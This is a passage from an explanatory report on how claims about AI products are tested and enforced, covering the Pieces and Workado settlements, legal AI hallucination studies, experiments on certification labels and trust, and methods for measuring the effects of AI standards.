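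In the Pieces announcement, the chief medical officer of a Houston hospital cited the low percentage of edits clinicians had made to the summaries. This is some evidence of quality, because doctors would probably correct a summary full of obvious mistakes. It is weak evidence about severe errors, because a busy doctor who trusts the summary may never open the record that contradicts it, and so may leave the error unedited.

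The same announcement compared the rate of less than 0.1% with studies in which up to 10% of medical records contained serious factual errors. A record may hold years of notes by dozens of people, so it has many more chances to contain a mistake than one short summary. In a fair comparison, doctors and the software would write summaries for the same patients, and the same reviewers would mark both without knowing who wrote which.

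Magesh and colleagues also included a competitor at a disadvantage, though for a sensible reason. They gave their questions to GPT-4 without access to a legal database and instructed it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did. This comparison is useful for a lawyer whose alternative is a chatbot without a legal database, but a vendor couldn't use it to show that its product beats a chatbot that can look up cases.

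The LexisNexis claim used a broad word for a narrow property, a fault that isn't in the table. Safetywashing is similar, since it presents a gain in general ability as progress on safety.

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often AI companies overclaim. Regulators tend to pick cases they can prove, and researchers tend to study prominent products with bold advertising. The Workado case was also unusually easy to document because the students had published the poor results alongside the good one. Regulators have much less to find when a company doesn't publish a bad test result, so the known cases may overrepresent claims whose evidence is public. Estimating a rate would require checking every claim in a random sample of advertised claims.

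### Sound systems and bad tests

A poor or outdated test can also make people trust a system less than they should. For example, a laboratory that rejected a model because of its uncorrected score on the physics benchmark with the faulty grader would have made the opposite mistake from Workado's customers.

The first version of the legal research study could have misled buyers in a similar way. It compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not directly on cases and statutes. TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI* relays the complaint that this was "comparing apples to oranges". The complaint was right, and the researchers added Westlaw's main research tool in an update on 30 May 2024. That tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated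 about twice as often.

Today the greater danger is that people will apply these figures to products the researchers never tested. LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025, and CoCounsel reached Westlaw that August. A law firm that rejects either in December 2026 because "Westlaw hallucinates a third of the time" is relying on a two-and-a-half-year-old test of different software. LLRX warns that the figures are old, but it also quotes a blog that says, in discussing the same study, that no legal AI product now on the market has solved the problem. That may well be true, and the *Farris* brief suggests that at least one product hadn't solved it. But tests from 2024 can't establish this for every product in 2026, just as a vendor can't use an old score to show that a new product is reliable.

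Even the FTC was careless with a number when it announced the Workado case. It said that testing had shown an accuracy of just 53% on general-purpose content, but in its own complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, and the best accuracy is 74.5%. The complaint also likens the detector to a coin toss for customers who submit only AI-written text. That comparison is fair for those customers, but a coin toss would also flag half of all human-written texts as AI-written, while the detector seems to have flagged about 4% of them. The advertising was still badly wrong, but the press release would give a teacher worried about false accusations a much worse impression of the detector than the students' results would.

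### What consumer law can correct

Section 5 of the FTC Act, the law behind the Workado case, prohibits deceptive commercial practices. It's well suited to precise claims because the FTC can object that a company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim, without having to establish how accurate the product is. For a buyer, this is a great advantage over having to test the product.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids Workado to make any claim about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence". The company must also keep the records behind such evidence, and the list would make a decent checklist for any evaluator:

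- the testing protocol and the reasons for choosing the methods and metrics
- the test data and where they came from
- any steps to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the data suit the expected uses
- the statistical analysis, including tables of each type of error

If Workado had written down why research abstracts were suitable for testing a tool for marketers, it would probably have noticed the problem itself.

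The advertisements ran until about June 2024, but the FTC didn't propose the settlement until April 2025, and the order became final that August. The order lasts 20 years but covers only Workado's products for detecting AI-made content. According to Truth in Advertising, a group that monitors deceptive marketing, the company didn't have to pay anything. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing as well, but the agency replied that the order already offered enough protection.

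Customers may not see the evidence either. The FTC's summary of the proposed order, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), described a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence on the product's web pages. The final order's definitions still mention such a statement, but none of its provisions requires one.

Texas imposed no penalty on Pieces, although state law allows up to $10,000 per violation, as Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) notes. For five years the company must avoid unsubstantiated claims and tell customers about known risks and the type of data behind its models. When it advertises a metric, it must explain what the metric means or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, have an independent auditor substantiate it. Pieces may choose the explanation, which is cheaper and would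 show what "severe" means, but only an audit would show a hospital whether the rate is right. The company told HIPAA Journal that the attorney general can end the agreement after one year on request.

Neither settlement produced a new measurement. Texas and Pieces still disagreed about the rate after signing, so hospitals learned that the number was in dispute but not what it should have been. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) advises healthcare companies to evaluate vendors' claims carefully, which is good advice but leaves the evaluation to them.

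Consumer law also can't make honest claims comparable when companies test on different material, such as student essays for one AI detector and product reviews for another. Vague praise is harder to challenge than a number. Workado's advertisements called its checker "one of the most trusted in the industry", but the FTC's only charge concerned the 98% accuracy claim. If companies conclude that vague praise is legally safer than numbers, enforcement could leave buyers with less information.

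A contract can give a large buyer more assurance than an advertisement can. Pieces said in 2023 that it contractually guaranteed its hallucination rate. Such a guarantee is valuable if the contract defines a severe error, specifies who will check which summaries and how many, and sets a financial penalty for failure. Without these terms, a hospital that suspects the rate is too high would first have to argue about how to measure it.

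## What test results do to the confidence of developers, deployers and users

A better test of AI scribes protects patients only if it changes what somebody does. In its plan for AI standards, NIST expects comparable measurement to help developers, deployers and users feel confident that AI systems are useful and trustworthy. But Lane (2026) points out in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, that there is no shared method for finding out whether standards have such effects. Most of the available evidence is about users, and most of that is about certification labels rather than test scores.

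### Trust, reliance and correct reliance

Suppose a clinic's staff check an AI system's draft replies to patients. Their trust is how far they say they would depend on the system. Their reliance is what they do, such as sending a draft unchanged. Their reliance is correct when they send the right drafts and stop the wrong ones. If p is the share of drafts that are right, a the share of right drafts that staff send, and r the share of wrong drafts that they stop, then the share of correct decisions is

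pa + (1 − p)r

Suppose 80% of the drafts are right, and staff send 90% of the right ones and stop 60% of the wrong ones. They decide correctly 84% of the time. The vendor then gets a certificate and the staff relax, sending 95% of the right drafts but stopping only 30% of the wrong ones. Reliance rises, with the share of all drafts sent going from 80% to 90%, but correct decisions fall from 84% to 82%.

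With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same change in behaviour would raise correct decisions from 88.5% to about 91.8%. The change helps only if more than about 86% of drafts are right. If sending a wrong draft does five times as much harm as holding back a right one, that threshold rises to about 97%. An increase in trust, or even in reliance, therefore can't show that a label is good for people unless the experiment also accounts for how good the system is.

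### Experiments with certification labels

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the population by age and gender. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. Participants rated their trust in each use from 0 to 100, learned about an existing Swiss label for digital services, and then rated the same two uses again, supposing that the AI had the label.

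After participants read about the label, average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8.4 points for high-stakes uses and 4.6 points for low-stakes ones. These effects are small to medium and probably overestimated, because no control group rated everything twice without a label. People who answer the same question before and after reading about a label can guess what the researchers are interested in.

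The label's coverage is more worrying. Its 35 criteria concern security, data protection, service reliability and fair treatment of users. In a separate set of 12 interviews, some people complained that the label left out how often the AI is right, and feared that it could lead to "blind trust". Yet median trust rose in every scenario, including medical diagnosis, where accuracy is surely what a patient most needs to know.

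A graded label could in principle do better, because it can also lower trust. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria a series of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Most of the products had a traffic-light label showing low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Trust, acceptance and intention to use rose with the level on the label, and participants said they would pay more for a product with a better label. Advertising slogans made no difference to these ratings, with or without a label.

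Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow one. Pfeuffer (2025) had seen the same pattern in an earlier experiment with a label for data security and privacy. This is a problem for voluntary labels, because a maker who expects a red light does better by not applying if buyers assume that an unlabelled product is average. Nearly every maker would want a label if buyers assumed the worst about products without one.

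The experiment shows that people pay attention to a label and understand whether it is favourable. A label could therefore improve their judgement or mislead them just as effectively, depending on whether it reflects real differences between products. The experiment can't show whether people's trust became more accurate, because Pfeuffer assigned the labels at random to products that don't exist.

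Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found much less. In an online experiment, they asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. Each person saw one of four advisers: an AI with no information about quality checks; an AI certified by TÜV, a German inspection company best known for checking cars; an AI mathematically proven to work correctly, a method called formal verification; or a certified human.

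| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | Feeling of understanding the adviser (1–5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,700 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,500 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,000 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,700 | €62,500 |

The differences in trust between the three AI advisers were small enough to be due to chance. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the effect of the proof on trust was −0.12 points, give or take about 0.22, so a large increase is unlikely. The result for money is less conclusive. People entrusted about €4,300 more to the verified AI than to the one with no information, but the margin of error was roughly €7,600, so a rise of €10,000 is still possible. A test based on ranks didn't find a clear difference either, despite the higher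 median.

The only clear change was in how well people thought they understood the adviser. They may in fact have understood it better, since participants who saw the proof also learned that it covered their risk preferences and investment goals, but the study did not test this.

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust*, also found that seals generally didn't affect trust in an AI system, although trust rose among people who trusted the organisation that issued the seal. A certifier's reputation may therefore matter more than what it checked, which is a drawback if it earned that reputation in another field, such as car inspection.

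The results may conflict because Scharowski and Pfeuffer showed the same people AI with and without labels, while each of Tausch's participants saw only one adviser. A label may matter more when people can compare products. If so, it would affect which product people buy more than how carefully they use it. The wording could also have contributed to the difference, because Tausch and colleagues told participants that the certificate didn't ensure that the AI worked correctly, a caveat few vendors would include with their own labels.

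### What people say about assurance

Surveys suggest that labels and certification matter more to people than the robo-adviser experiment by Tausch and colleagues does, in which verifying the adviser didn't measurably raise trust. In Scharowski's survey, 81% of participants said they would prefer an AI with a label, and 71% said they would be more likely to accept its decisions. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey analysis by Todd and Seay in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. Wischnewski and colleagues found that people wanted verification more than any other kind of seal, even though they understood it least.

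The answers differ for several reasons. A question about independent assurance makes respondents think about assurance, while a person opening a banking app may be thinking about fees. Respondents can say yes without having to pay for the certified product or give up a convenient one. They also probably imagine a competent inspector who checks the things they care about, but a real certificate may cover only management procedures. Finally, people aren't very good at predicting their own reactions.

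Such surveys are still useful evidence of what people think companies owe them. They are weak evidence that a new standard would raise trust, and no evidence that the extra trust would go to systems that deserve it.

### What people learn from performance

Information about results seems to influence people more than certificates do. In the second part of the robo-adviser experiment, participants read that five years had passed and that their investment had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. Tausch and colleagues report that ratings of trust and dependability differed substantially between the two outcomes, whichever adviser participants had.

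This supports publishing test scores less than it seems to, because one investment is weak evidence of how good an adviser is. In the story, the state of the market was one of the reasons for the gain or loss. People who react strongly to a single outcome and hardly at all to a proof are relying on the poorer evidence. A clinic could go wrong in the same way by dropping a new scribe after an embarrassing mistake in its first week, even though it was the better of two products.

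Showing users a system's measured accuracy would give them evidence from a much larger sample, but they would still have to decide which answers to accept, even if the figure were perfectly accurate. Suppose people know that a system is right 80% of the time and accept 80% of its answers, more or less at random. Their reliance looks ideally calibrated because it matches the system's accuracy, but they decide correctly only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while somebody who accepts every answer does so 80% of the time.

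Overall accuracy is most useful for deciding whether to use a system at all, or whether to prefer it to one's own judgement. To judge a single answer, people need to know where errors are likely. Experiments on the effects of accuracy information should therefore count both how many wrong answers people catch and how many right ones they reject, because a trust rating can't distinguish the two.

### When a badge makes people check less

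The most direct evidence that certification makes people less careful comes from a study summarised by OwnYourAI, an AI vendor. Average trust before use was 3.53 for certified systems and 3.19 for uncertified ones. Average vigilance was 3.67 for certified systems and 3.87 for uncertified ones. The vendor reports these differences as a 10.7% increase in trust and a 5.2% reduction in vigilance, but percentages mean little on a rating scale without a true zero.

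These figures measure first impressions, which experience may correct if a product's mistakes are easy to see. A user will soon notice if a certified voice assistant keeps playing the wrong song, but a doctor who skims the notes of a certified AI scribe may never notice a wrong dose, and so has no reason to become vigilant again. The risk is probably greatest for systems that fail rarely and in ways that are hard to notice, which are also the systems most likely to earn a certificate.

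People can also assume that a seal covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business practices and security, but it raised customers' expectations of the quality of the goods. In Scharowski's interviews, 11 of 12 people understood "security" on the Swiss label roughly as its makers did, but only two correctly understood "fair user interaction".

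The robo-adviser experiment, however, showed little sign of complacency. Mistrust of the AI was almost identical with no information (3.97 out of 5), a certificate (3.93) and a proof (3.92). Pfeuffer's results also suggest that a red light on a label can make people more cautious. And less checking isn't always bad. Doctors have limited time, so if a certificate reliably identified the best scribes, it would make sense to check those less and others more.

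The evidence is too thin to say how large the problem is. These studies mostly used ratings and imagined products, but complacency shows in how carefully a tired person checks the two-hundredth note. A better experiment would give doctors notes with planted errors, show some of them a certificate, and count the errors each group catches. Until someone does this for a given kind of product, it's safest for a clinic to ignore the certificate when deciding how much staff should check, and to reduce checking only when its own records show few mistakes.

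### How deployers read results

Deployers have more time and expertise than most users, but they often have trouble with test results too. For the Evaluation Cards project, Reuel and colleagues interviewed a dozen people, including staff of government agencies that test AI, an assistant to a member of the European Parliament, and people who evaluate models or agents at companies. Nearly all the technical evaluators were concerned about whether anyone could rerun a test. The policy staff all wanted to know who had reported a score, and they wanted a clear message that they didn't have to piece together from technical details.

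Both groups found it hard to tell whether two scores were comparable, and ten people discussed the detail lost when a report reduces a benchmark to one number. For example, someone who looked up GPT-5's result on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, in the project's database would have found scores from three organisations, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Depending on whether they saw only the lowest or only the highest score, a reader would think the model got about one problem in seven wrong or about one in ninety.

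These interviews show what people want from a test result, but not how much the result counts when they choose a product. None of the interviewees' job descriptions mentions purchasing. Scoring sheets from public tenders are better evidence of how much results count, because they record what the buyer rewarded. In Ontario's tender for AI scribes, the accuracy of the notes had a weight of 4%. One province's tender can't show what buyers generally do, but it shows that a buyer can commission a common test and then give it very little influence.

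Simpler presentation helps, at some cost. Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 practitioners, among them software developers, a maintenance manager and an AI manager at a manufacturer. They showed them prototype labels, modelled on the EU's energy labels, for two programs that recognise objects in images:

| | MobileNetV3Small | EfficientNetB4 |
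|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | A | C |
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 81.3% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Energy per image, in watt-seconds | 0.61 | 1.64 |

The interviewees thought such labels would help people without technical training make decisions and talk to specialists. They disagreed about whether developers should be allowed to certify themselves or need a third party to do it. They had volunteered for a study of AI labels, and five were former colleagues of the researchers, so they may have been unusually sympathetic to the idea.

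The program with the better grade makes almost twice as many mistakes. It gets an A because the grade combines accuracy with speed and energy use. The label shows each component, but a buyer who reads only the large letter could still choose the wrong program for sorting X-rays. Fischer and colleagues also observed that the labels led interviewees to give sustainability a higher priority. That may well be good, but it means a label can change what buyers look for as well as what they know. The people who decide how much each component counts towards the grade therefore have some influence over every purchase, although the software behind these labels lets users adjust those weights.

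### Whether shared tests change what developers do

A developer usually has its own results before it sees those of a shared test. Suppose it has decided to release an agent if the agent handles at least 90% of letters correctly, and its own test gives 96%. If a shared test then gives 93%, the developer has learned something but will still release the agent. Only a score below 90% could change the decision, and even then the developer might blame the test, and would sometimes be right.

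An outsider would need to know what the developer planned before seeing the result of a shared test to show that the test changed a release, and companies seldom publish such plans. An announcement that a model was "delayed for further safety testing" wouldn't be enough, because the developer's own tests or a late shipment of chips might have caused the same delay.

Developers evidently change their systems in response to shared tests when a public ranking is at stake, but the best-documented changes aren't encouraging. Meta customised a version of Llama 4 to appeal to Arena's voters, and newer language models owe much of their lead on some benchmarks to training on similar tasks. Whether such changes improve the product depends on how closely the test resembles what customers need.

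A shared test could also change how developers document their work. Reuel and colleagues describe a hypothetical engineer who uses Evaluation Cards before a release to find gaps in the company's report. The example illustrates the tool's intended use but is not evidence of its effects.

### Measuring the effect of a standard

Lane proposes treating an AI standard as an intervention whose effect researchers can estimate, like a job-training scheme or a new medicine. The effect is the difference between what happened with the standard and what would have happened without it. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without it, so researchers need a comparison group.

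Suppose some clinics start to buy only scribes tested to a new standard. In the year before, their doctors caught 60% of the serious errors in AI-written notes, and a year later they catch 75%. It is tempting to credit the standard with all 15 points. But at similar clinics that ignored the standard, the share rose from 58% to 68%, perhaps because doctors everywhere were getting used to scribes. If A is the average for the clinics with the standard, C the average for the others, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after, the estimated effect is

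(A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀) = 15 − 10 = 5 points

Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that without the standard both groups would have improved by the same amount. The comparison group can use an existing standard, since the practical question may be whether the new one works better.

Lane would trace a standard through a chain of steps, from the experts' time spent writing it to its effects on innovation, costs and trustworthiness. The main early outcome is adoption, because an unused standard has no effect. Researchers could estimate adoption from purchases and downloads, citations, surveys of potential users, and checks of whether companies' published material follows the standard. Later outcomes depend on the application. For software that combines records from several social services, one outcome might be how many people an agency wrongly refuses help.

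The obstacles are considerable:

- Standards are mostly voluntary, so the organisations that adopt them differ from the rest. A clinic that cares enough to demand tested scribes might have improved faster anyway.
- Many products follow several standards at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one.
- There may be too few adopters, or adopters that are too much alike, for any statistical method to work.
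- Researchers need data from before the standard takes effect, so they have to plan the study early.
- Final effects can take a long time. Lane cites agricultural research, where the most common delay before a return on investment was 11 to 20 years. An AI standard could be obsolete by then.
- An effect in hospitals may not carry over to banks.

Random assignment would deal with the self-selection, although Lane warns that randomised trials can be very expensive. A purchasing agency might run a fairly cheap one by giving a random half of its clinics the comparable test results before they choose a scribe, and the other half only the vendors' brochures. After a few months, it could compare the products each group had bought and the number of errors that reached patients' records. The clinics with only brochures would be no worse off than most buyers are now.

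The choice of outcome matters at least as much as the comparison group. Lane recognises that many AI standards aim at justified trust, but suggests measuring whether communities become more confident in using AI, which doesn't show whether that confidence is justified. Lane also writes that standards developed with the people who will use them "inevitably" increase innovation and trust, which assumes an effect the proposal is supposed to test. The approach has not yet been tried on standards of any kind.
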